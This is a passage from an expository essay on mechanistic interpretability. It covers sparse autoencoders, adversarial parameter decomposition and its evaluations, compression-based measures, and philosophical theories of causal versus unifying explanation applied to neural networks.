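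Random networks provide a test of the method. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply. The text and the SAE alone were therefore not enough to produce the stability seen in the trained model.

To find out whether matched parts do the same job, researchers can ablate them in both networks. McCann did this with ten components of the bracket networks, such as attention heads. After aligning the networks, he used the effects of ablations in one to predict the effects in another. The correlation was only 0.52 to 0.69, although most of the networks had almost identical outputs. Chen and colleagues had more success with a latent in GPT-2 Small that reduced the influence of an attention head by directing its attention to the first token. After they transferred the latent to GPT-2 Medium, ablations showed that it had the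 same effect on one head there but the opposite effect on another. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) describes a test that sets universal and other neurons to zero, which can show whether universal neurons matter more, but not why they are universal.

Separating the effects of data and architecture would require changing one while holding the other fixed. If the feature for Supreme Court citations comes from the data, it should disappear in a transformer trained without legal texts, but it might appear in a recurrent network trained on the original data. Neurons that switch off attention heads should still appear in that transformer but not in the recurrent network. None of these studies appears to have run such a comparison on language models. The four families in SharedSAE differ in both data and design, but all four are transformers and their training data probably overlap.

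## Short descriptions of a network's parameters

Sparse autoencoders describe a network's activations, so their dictionaries can contain directions that the network never uses. Parameter decomposition starts from the weights, which determine what the network does with its activations. Bushnaq and colleagues' version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), builds on attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) and stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), earlier methods that the same group had applied mainly to toy models.

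### Splitting weight matrices into rank-one parts

VPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one matrices and a remainder:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each rank-one part measures how far the input points along v and adds that amount of u to the output. The matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, because a network may store more mechanisms than it has dimensions.

A second network, trained together with the parts, gives every part a causal-importance score between 0 and 1 at each token. A score of 0 means that we can remove the part at that token, fully or partly, without changing the output. A score of 1 means that we can't. Training has four aims:

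- *Parameter-faithful*: the parts add up to the original weights. The remainder Δ guarantees this, and training keeps Δ small and requires the output not to depend on it.
- *Minimal*: as few parts as possible are important at each token.
- *Mechanistically faithful*: removing any combination of unimportant parts leaves the output unchanged.
- *Simple*: each part does as little as possible. Otherwise the whole network could count as one part.

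A rank-one matrix isn't necessarily simple. In the three-unit network that computes the absolute value of x, the output weights (1, 1, 0) are a single rank-one matrix, although positive and negative inputs use different weights. Splitting this matrix into (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) doesn't make the description more minimal, since one part is important on each input either way. VPD therefore adds a penalty of about n·log₂(1 + n) for a part that is important n times. On 500 positive and 500 negative inputs, the penalty is 9,967 for the single part and 8,969 in total for the two separate parts.

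Bushnaq and colleagues partly justify this penalty in terms of description length. An error in a part does damage every time the network uses that part, so a sender has to transmit frequently used parts more precisely. They don't claim that the penalty is optimal.

### Removing unused parts in any combination

The third aim is stricter than it may seem. Suppose someone splits the idle third unit's output weight of 0 into two parts, +1 and −1. They claim that on positive inputs only the +1 part is important, and that the first unit's output weight and the −1 part are both unimportant. For x = 3, the first and third units are both at 3, and the results are:

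| Parts removed | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| The first unit's weight and the −1 part | 3 |
| The first unit's weight only | 0 |
| The −1 part only | 6 |

If we tested this account only by removing all the supposedly unimportant parts together, it would pass, and we would wrongly attribute the output to the idle unit. Removing the parts one at a time shows that the account is false. The correct account, in which the first unit's weight is important and the third unit has no parts, passes every test.

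The same requirement that excludes the lookup table with one invented component per input also lets researchers combine explanations. If they can remove unimportant parts in any combination, they can also keep any of them, so the parts that matter for one input, together with those that matter for another, should still give the right output for both. A unificationist needs something like this, because explanations of single inputs are of little use if they stop working when combined.

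### Random and adversarial ablation

Nobody can test every combination of thousands of parts. SPD samples them, multiplying each part by

m = g + (1 − g)·r

where g is the part's importance and r is a random number between 0 and 1. An important part always stays on, while an unimportant one can take any strength. VPD also does this, but adds an optimiser that searches for the values of r that change the output most.

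Testing with random values of r can miss faults whose effects mostly cancel. Suppose we split the third unit's zero weight into 100 parts of +0.1 and 100 parts of −0.1, and label them all unimportant. For x = 1, random values of r typically change the output by about 0.4, but removing all the negative parts changes it by 10. Bushnaq and colleagues found that when they trained without the adversarial search, they could later use it to find ablations that made the model's predictions worse than random.

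The worst case can also be too strict a test. A network may contain many real circuits that are inactive on a given input but still add a little noise to the output. An unrestricted search could remove only the circuits whose noise is negative, which would produce a large error even if the decomposition is sound. The same problem arises in proofs about networks when the worst must be assumed about noise. In their evaluation, the researchers therefore make the search use the same values of r for a whole batch of texts, so that it finds systematic faults instead of exploiting the noise in one text. They don't have a satisfactory answer to how robust a decomposition needs to be.

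### Results on a small language model

The researchers decomposed 24 weight matrices of a language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the embeddings. About 10,000 parts remained in use, of which an average of 205 were important at each token. The table shows how well the model predicted text with different parts switched on. The last column gives the share of the original training compute that would have produced an equally good model.

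| Parts switched on | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important parts, and the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Important parts only | 2.94 | 12% |

The supposedly unimportant parts evidently still do something, since the model predicts better with random amounts of them than with none.

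Robustness to adversarial ablation was limited. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40 after 320 steps. A model that gave every token the same probability would score at most 10.8, so a long enough search makes this model far worse than uniform guessing. VPD is thus more faithful than a method that tests only random ablations, but it doesn't fully meet its third aim.

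The count of 205 leaves out the network that computes each part's score. Going by the dimensions in the paper, this network has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model, and we need it to find out which parts matter on a new input. If a scoring network is powerful, its choice of parts can itself carry information about the answer. Powerful alignment maps led to a similar problem when they were used to find algorithms in random networks. Bushnaq and colleagues say that they could easily get almost perfect reconstruction by training directly on the model with only its important parts, but that this would be a form of cheating. Adversarial ablation limits the cheating because the scoring network can force a part to stay on but can't force one to stay off.

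### Comparison with transcoders

The researchers compared VPD with transcoders on the model's four MLP layers, which process each token position separately. When each method was trained in its standard way, VPD predicted text better for a given number of active parts or latents, and for a given number of active parameters. But VPD trains on the model's final output, whereas transcoders normally train to reproduce each layer's activations.

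When the researchers trained the transcoders on the final output too, VPD lost its overall lead. Some transcoders trained on the original model's activations raised the loss by 0.23 when tested on those activations, compared with about 0.42 for VPD. But when each transcoder received the output of the transcoders before it, those trained on the original activations raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5. VPD stayed between about 0.32 and 0.42 in every test. Training seems to have fitted the transcoders to one particular arrangement of replacements, which counts against their mechanistic faithfulness.

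VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. It used 6,500 to 7,000 parts (by a different count from the 10,000 above) as the number available varied from half to four times the usual, while the number of transcoder latents in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary. VPD's steady count makes sense, because if VPD split one mechanism into many narrow parts and marked only one as important, switching on the others would spoil the output.

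A second test is less convincing. The researchers counted how many parts of a small decomposition had more than one close match in a large one. The share was 57% for one kind of transcoder and 2.7% for VPD. The low share could mean that VPD's parts don't split, or that they have few matches of any kind. The best matches between VPD's read directions (the v vectors) across different seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.52, compared with 0.81 for the same kind of transcoder with standard training. VPD's whole rank-one parts averaged only 0.28. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, a stable number of parts doesn't imply that each part is a unique unit of the network.

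### Six parts or 150

The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". To explain this, the researchers searched for a small set of parts that would preserve the prediction. Testing each set only with everything else switched off, they found one with six parts. Four carry the female gender of "princess" to the next word, and the other two respond to the verb "lost" and favour an object pronoun. With only these six parts switched on, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895.

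Adversarial ablation of the other parts reduces the probability of "her" to less than 0.0005, so this short explanation is not as good as it looks. The six parts are enough to produce the word but not to suppress the computations that favour other words, so they explain why "her" is a possible answer better than they explain why the network as a whole chooses it. When the researchers included adversarial ablation in the search, they got a set of 150 parts.

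The corresponding set for "The prince lost his crown" has 160 parts, 95 of which appear at the same positions in the set for the princess sentence, so the two explanations together need 215 parts instead of 310. The prince sentence also has a six-part version. When the model ran on the princess sentence with those six parts, it predicted "his". This suggests that "his" is the model's default and that "princess" overrides it, which a list of parts for the princess sentence alone wouldn't have shown.

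### An edit by hand

If we know what a part reads and writes, we should be able to change the model's behaviour by changing that part. The researchers chose a part that is important at the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its write direction (the vector u) with one that raises the score of the letter "o", and the model then completed emoticons as surprised faces, as they had intended.

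They compared the hand edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small change to a weight matrix. With ten training examples, LoRA caused less unwanted change than the hand edit near the emoticons but more elsewhere. With 947 examples, it did better than the hand edit in both places. The researchers had used the VPD part to find the training examples, so LoRA's results also depended partly on the decomposition. They call the emoticon edit a cherry-picked example because the model has several parts that deal almost exclusively with emoticons.

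The edit is a useful causal test of one part's label, but it doesn't show that most parts could be edited this way. The group that developed VPD ran all of these evaluations, on a model it had also trained. Tests by other groups on other models would be stronger evidence.

### Describing parameters and describing computation

Even a perfect decomposition of this kind might not give the shortest explanation of what a network does. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that a short description of the parameters is only a proxy for a short description of the computation, which also includes how the parts interact with the network's non-linear units.

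Two invented examples show how the proxy can fail. Suppose a layer has 1,000 ReLU units, each with its own threshold. One rank-one part sends a number x to all of them, and a second adds up their outputs:

y = Σᵢ uᵢ · max(0, vᵢx − tᵢ)

The graph of y may have one bend or 1,000, depending on the values of uᵢ and vᵢ. The description has two parts either way, but the graph with 1,000 bends takes much longer to describe.

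A simple computation can also need a long description in VPD. A layer that copies a list of 768 independent numbers can be described as "copy the input", but its matrix has rank 768, so VPD needs at least 768 rank-one parts to describe it.

Grouping the parts could help with the second example. Bushnaq and colleagues propose a method that charges each group, every time it is important,

log₂ k + α·r

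where k is the number of groups and r is the total rank of the parts in the group. The first term is the cost of naming the group to someone who already has the full list. The second represents the cost of describing its contents to someone who wants to understand a single input. They include the first term because explanations of different inputs should be easier to unify if they use the same groups.

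The grouping depends on α. With 10,000 groups and α = 10, the method merges two equally common rank-one parts if each is important more than about 60% of the time that the other is. With α = 60, the threshold is about 90%. Friedman had similar difficulty deciding what counts as one law. The researchers didn't tune α carefully and rarely used the groups, because single parts were usually interpretable already.

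The method also groups parts only if they are important at the same token. The two heads in the induction pattern act at different positions, so the method might never group their parts, even though neither head could continue a sequence without the other.

### A minimum level of faithfulness

VPD's loss is a sum of five terms whose coefficients the researchers choose, so training can give up some faithfulness in return for fewer parts. Ordinary MDL also trades an explanation's complexity against its faithfulness, measured by the number of bits needed to correct it, because noisy data shouldn't be fitted perfectly. But researchers have a network's exact weights and can run it on any input. Gauderis and colleagues therefore propose setting a minimum level of faithfulness first and then looking for the least complex explanation that reaches it.

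For the network that tracks the depth of brackets, the two-part code with 1,000 familiar brackets favoured the explanation that left out the activation a₂. This explanation misread the 1% of brackets at depth 4, so an error limit of 0.5% would have excluded it, but a limit of 2% would not. The researcher still has to choose how much error to accept, but that choice is easier to discuss than the coefficients of a loss.

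Gauderis and colleagues divide complexity into two parts. *Representation complexity* is the length of a description of the network's components and the connections between them. *Interpretation complexity* is the additional complexity of relating those components to human concepts. They illustrate representation complexity with a linear classifier that takes 64 numbers and scores two animals and two colours. They count 8 bits for each parameter and 16 for each component or connection.

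| Description of the classifier | Components and connections | Parameters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block | 3 | 256 | 2,096 bits |
| Colours also use the animal pathway | 10 | 208 | 1,824 bits |
| Separate pathways | 9 | 200 | 1,744 bits |

The last step removes a connection from the animal pathway to the colour scores. This leaves the behaviour unchanged only if the colour scores didn't depend on that connection, so the shorter description also omits a causally irrelevant part.

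### Does a shorter description help people understand?

The parsimony criterion that Gauderis and colleagues derive compares the two kinds of complexity. Replacing one description of a network with a shorter one improves the explanation if and only if

decrease in representation complexity ≥ increase in interpretation complexity

Separating the pathways saves 80 bits, so it is an improvement unless the new components take more than 80 extra bits to interpret. Here they shouldn't take any extra bits. But replacing components that match familiar concepts with obscure non-linear ones could also shorten a description, and interpreting the new components could then take more extra bits than the compression saves.

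The criterion follows from adding the two costs. It specifies what to compare, but we have no way to measure the second cost, which depends on who is trying to understand the network. Gauderis and colleagues offer two reasons to expect that compression will usually help.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's weak principle of explanatory optimism is the conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of systems such as neural networks. Gauderis and colleagues suggest building this conjecture into the code by giving shorter codewords to descriptions that are easier to interpret. Any compression under such a code automatically meets the parsimony criterion. But to design the code, we would already have to know which descriptions are easier to interpret. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that the code in the classifier example isn't of this kind. Their theorem therefore shows what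 a suitable code would achieve, but not that sparsity or low rank provides one.

The second is a result about compositional sparsity. Any function that a computer can calculate efficiently can be built from smaller functions that each have only a few inputs. The number of smaller functions grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem, but it could still be billions. A neural network already consists of additions and multiplications of two numbers at a time, and nobody finds it easy to understand in that form. The result makes it more reasonable to look for a decomposition into small pieces, but it doesn't imply that the pieces will be few or familiar. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test either idea on trained networks.

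### Compressible networks without short explanations

A network can be easy to compress for reasons that have little to do with how it works. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, compressed Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, for example by rounding their weights. They measured how much they could compress each model before its loss rose by more than a fixed amount. This limit was closely related to the local learning coefficient, which depends on how much room there is to change the parameters without making the predictions much worse. For rounding, the relation was linear over much of training.

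This is good evidence that compressibility measures something real about a network, but we can't identify a mechanism from either number. In the three-unit network, we can leave out the idle unit's input weight because its value makes no difference, and this saves bits whether or not we know that the other two units compute an absolute value.

A network with random weights is a more extreme case. A short program and a random seed can reproduce every weight exactly, even if there are billions. This is close to the shortest possible description of the parameters, but there may be no short explanation of how the network gets from a particular input to its output.

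A trained network can also be transmitted without sending its weights. *Does Compression Imply Generalization* uses a code in which the sender and receiver share the inputs, the starting weights and the training procedure, so the sender transmits only the labels. After each block of labels, both train the network on all the labels sent so far, and its predictions let the sender encode the next block in fewer bits. Once the receiver has all the labels, they can train the same final network. This code takes more bits than encoding the labels with the final network would. For image classifiers, the number of extra bits correlated at 0.9 or above with how much worse they did on new images than on their training images. The extra bits therefore indicate how well a network will generalise, but someone could use the code without learning anything about how the network recognises an image.

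## Should causal tests come before unification, after it or alongside it?

A researcher can compress a network without finding out what causes its outputs, or describe the causes without compressing anything. Anyone who values both compression and causal description needs a view about what to do when they conflict.

Kitcher puts unification first. If our causal beliefs come from the search for unifying patterns, as he claims, they can't serve as an independent check on that search. His view has the advantage of covering mathematics too, but it still faces Barnes's objection about the direction of explanation.

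### Explanations that disunify

Gijsbers (2007) rejects unification as a standard for explanation, claiming that it is neither sufficient nor necessary.

To show that it isn't sufficient, he imagines a town destroyed by a tornado. Only a list of the inhabitants survives, recording their clubs and whether each man was bald. Every member of the Rotary club was bald. From this generalisation we can derive that John, a member, was bald, and likewise for all the others. If the club was large enough, these extra conclusions outweigh the addition of an extra pattern, even though belonging to the club didn't make John bald.

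We might try to exclude this by allowing only laws of nature as general premises, but Gijsbers points out that accidental generalisations sometimes explain things too. If all Rotary members were bald, that would explain why none of them belonged to the Luxuriant Flowing Hair Club. Kitcher could reply that a complete science would derive everyone's baldness from biology, so the Rotary generalisation would add nothing. That may be true, but researchers have to judge explanations with the evidence they have.

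The claim that unification isn't necessary is more surprising. Gerhard Schurz argued that an explanation must replace something puzzling with something less puzzling, so that our beliefs fit together better overall. In his example, your colleague Peter falls past your office window, and the explanation is that the fire brigade is testing a jumping sheet. Gijsbers replies that if the test makes the fall almost certain, the test can't be much more probable than the fall. If the brigade drops Peter past your window on one day in 10,000, he falls past it at least that often. We stop asking questions because fire brigades don't make us curious, not because the test is more probable than the fall.

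This argument isn't decisive, because one improbable fact can account for several others. The test, for example, might also explain the fire engine outside and the crowd on the pavement. Gijsbers gives a better example, Max Planck's explanation of black-body radiation, the light that a hot object gives off at different wavelengths. Planck's explanation relied on quanta, which conflicted with the wave theory of light and so broke many established connections between facts. At first almost nobody was willing to believe it, not even Planck. But Gijsbers argues that anyone who did believe it had a good explanation. In his view, unifying power only helps us decide whether to believe an explanation's premises.

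A unificationist can answer, correctly, that quantum theory eventually connected more facts than it had separated. But it is hard to see why Planck's derivation would have explained nothing without those later successes, which gave physicists more reason to believe his premises. Similarly, suppose researchers believed that induction heads complete every repeated sequence, and then found that a separate circuit handles surnames. Their theory would become less unified, but the new circuit would still explain how the network completes surnames.

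### Two explanations of a balloon

Salmon defended the causal view for years, but came to think that causal and unifying explanations complement each other. He describes a boy on a plane holding a helium balloon by its string. When the plane accelerates for take-off, the balloon moves forwards. The causal explanation is that the rear wall pushes on the air, so the pressure is higher at the back of the cabin, and the air pushes the light balloon towards the front. The unifying explanation uses Einstein's principle that acceleration is equivalent to gravity, so the balloon moves forwards for the same reason that it rises in a room.

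In another example, a baby can shift its carriage across a smooth floor when the brakes are on, but hardly at all when they are off. We could explain this by adding up all the forces between the baby and the carriage. Or we could say that with the brakes off, the two form a nearly isolated system, so their total momentum can't change. Salmon thinks both explanations are legitimate in each case, and the choice between them often depends on the audience.

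This seems right, but in each case the two explanations give the same predictions about what would happen if we changed something. For example, both predict that the balloon would move backwards if the plane braked. The examples don't help us judge a unifying explanation that gets the effects of such changes wrong, like a short description of a network that includes an idle unit.

In quantum mechanics, a few general principles yield the correlations between distant particles, but physicists have ruled out local causal mechanisms of the usual kind. Salmon concludes that the theory explains these correlations in the unifying sense but not in the causal sense. Neural networks don't raise this difficulty, because we can follow every step from input to output.

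Weber and Van Dyck (2002), in *Unification and explanation*, also argue that some explanations unify while others must be causal, and that neither kind is more fundamental. Salmon hoped that both kinds could be parts of one ideal text containing everything there is to say about an event. *Causation, Unification, and the Adequacy of Explanations of Facts* quotes the objection that scientists' criteria for understanding have varied through history, so the ideal text would have to vary too.

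### Removing what makes no difference

Michael Strevens gives unification a more limited role. His "kairetic" account combines the causal and unification approaches but is closer to the causal one, according to AcaWiki's *The Causal and Unification Accounts of Explanation Unified*, a summary of his 2004 paper. The account starts with a causal model, a set of true statements that entail an event by way of its causes. *Depth*, a review of his later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that Strevens then tries to extract the factors that made a difference.

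Suppose we want to explain why the three-unit network's output is above 2 when x is 3. The procedure goes roughly as follows:

1. Start with the full model. The units are at 3, 0 and 3, and their output weights are 1, 1 and 0.
2. Remove the third unit. It still follows that the output is above 2.
3. Remove the value of the second unit. It can't be negative, so the output must still be above 2.
4. Replace "the first unit is at 3" with "the first unit is above 2".
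5. Stop there, because a weaker claim, such as "the first unit is above 1", would no longer guarantee the result.

The explanation now covers every input above 2. Unification determined how much detail to keep, but it started from a model that was already causal.

The output is also above 2 when x is −3, this time because of the second unit. We could cover both cases by saying that the first or the second unit is above 2. Strevens requires explanations to be cohesive, which is meant to rule out combinations of unrelated causal processes like this one. Kitcher's rule against gerrymandered terms has much the same purpose.

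Backup causes are a problem for this procedure. Suppose Billy's rock breaks a bottle, and Suzy's rock would have broken it if his had missed. If the model includes both throws, we could apparently remove Billy's and still derive that the bottle breaks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* says that avoiding the problem depends on a further assumption about how the two throws are causally related. Ablations can mislead in the same way. If a second circuit takes over when we ablate the first, the output stays the same, even though the first circuit was producing it before the ablation.

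Strevens also takes causal influence for granted, whereas Kitcher wanted to explain it. This assumption is a drawback in philosophy but only a small one for neural networks, because their weights specify how each activation affects the next layer.

### Four conditions for a valid explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply a causal requirement before they compare explanations of networks at all. They count an explanation as valid only if it meets four conditions:

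- *Model-level*: it is about the network itself, not about something outside it, such as the method used to sample its outputs.
- *Ontic*: it refers to real entities inside the network.
- *Causal-mechanistic*: it traces a continuous chain of causes, step by step, to the behaviour it explains.
- *Falsifiable*: it makes predictions that we can test.

They then compare valid explanations by virtues such as simplicity and unification. Their own example shows why this second stage is necessary. A complete record of a network's calculations on an input meets all four conditions, but they don't consider it a good explanation because it compresses nothing and treats every input separately.

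Ayonrinde and Jaburi also rated how well four methods take each virtue into account. One of these, clustering, sorts inputs or activations into groups and uses a typical member of each group to predict what the network does with the rest. The table shows three of the ratings.

| | Clustering | SAEs | Circuits | Compact proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal-mechanistic | Poor | Moderate | Good | Good |
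| Unification | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Appeal to general laws | Poor | Poor | Poor | Moderate |

These ratings are Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own judgements. They rate circuits as poor on unification because researchers usually study one circuit at a time and don't give explanations of related tasks extra credit for sharing parts. Others might rate some methods differently, since the rubric allows a moderate rating for methods that could recognise unification, even if people don't typically use them that way. SAEs could qualify because one dictionary has to describe all of a layer's activations. Compact proofs could also qualify because a good explanation can let a verifier cover many inputs with one calculation.

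The moderate causal rating for SAEs is also hard to reconcile with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view that validity is all or nothing. An SAE explains only part of a network and has to be combined with other explanations to give a full chain of causes. It isn't clear whether we should compare the virtues of an SAE explanation before combining it with the others.

The requirement for causal tests concerns which explanations to accept, not the order of work, so researchers can meet it even if they need some idea of a network's parts before they can ablate them. A researcher can use a short description to decide what to ablate, and reject the description if the ablation has no effect.

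### More than one correct decomposition

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that a network need not have one true decomposition. This challenges our assumption so far that explanations compete. In neuroscience, one explanation can treat a neuron's firing as a single step, while another explains the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels. Both describe mechanisms, but at different levels.

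Researchers often treat feature splitting as a sign that they haven't yet found the network's real features. Williams and colleagues question this assumption, because different decompositions may suit different purposes, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

This is a useful correction, but it works best when one description fits inside another, as ion channels fit inside neurons. If two decompositions imply different results for the same ablation, at least one of them is wrong about the network, even if both are useful.

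According to Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* (2019), one person understands a thing better than another if they can generate more of the relevant information about it from a shorter, accurate representation. He measures the representation's length with a version of the two-part code. He gives the example of a student who memorised a long logic proof for an exam. If the student had forgotten one step, he would have been lost, whereas an experienced logician could reconstruct the proof from its main ideas.

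Wilkenfeld thinks a compression improves understanding only if a person could recover the information from it, which would exclude a zip file. The context determines what kind of information is relevant, and that information may or may not be causal.

### An email filter under each position

Suppose we study an email filter on 1,000 emails and have two accounts of when it flags one. The bit counts are invented.

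- The short account takes 40 bits. The filter flags an email if a latent for capital letters is active.
- The long account takes 120 bits. The filter flags an email if at least two of three latents are active. These respond to unknown senders, links and requests for money.

Both accounts give the right output for all 1,000 emails, because in this sample the capital letters appear in exactly the emails that have at least two of the other properties. We then find that ablating the latent for capital letters never changes the output, while ablating the others has exactly the effects that the long account predicts.

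| Position | Preferred account before the ablations | Preferred account after the ablations |
|---|---|---|
| Kitcher | Short | Long |
| Gijsbers | Undecided | Long |
| Salmon | Short for unification, undecided for mechanism | Long for mechanism, no overall ranking |
| Strevens | Undecided | Long |
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | Undecided | Long |
| Williams and colleagues | Depends on the purpose | Long, except perhaps for predicting similar emails |
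| Wilkenfeld | Short for predicting similar emails | Short for that purpose, long for predicting the effects of changes |

Before the ablations, Kitcher's standard favours the short account, which derives the same outputs from one type of fact instead of three. Afterwards, he can add the ablation results to the facts scientists want to derive, and the short account gets those results wrong. For Strevens and for Ayonrinde and Jaburi, the short account's 40 bits never count in its favour, because it doesn't describe a cause of the output. Gijsbers would accept the long account because it describes causes, even if it unified nothing.

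Wilkenfeld's standard differs most from the others after the ablations. Someone who only wants to predict what the filter will do with similar emails still needs only the short account, which takes a third of the bits. The short account would no longer be enough if a friend started writing to them in capitals.

The long account and a complete record of the filter's calculations both predict the results of the ablations correctly, so causal tests can't distinguish between them. Strevens would remove the details that make no difference, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi would prefer the long account because it is simpler than the record. Williams and colleagues could keep both, as descriptions at different levels. On Gijsbers's view, both explain the output, and being shorter doesn't make one a better explanation.
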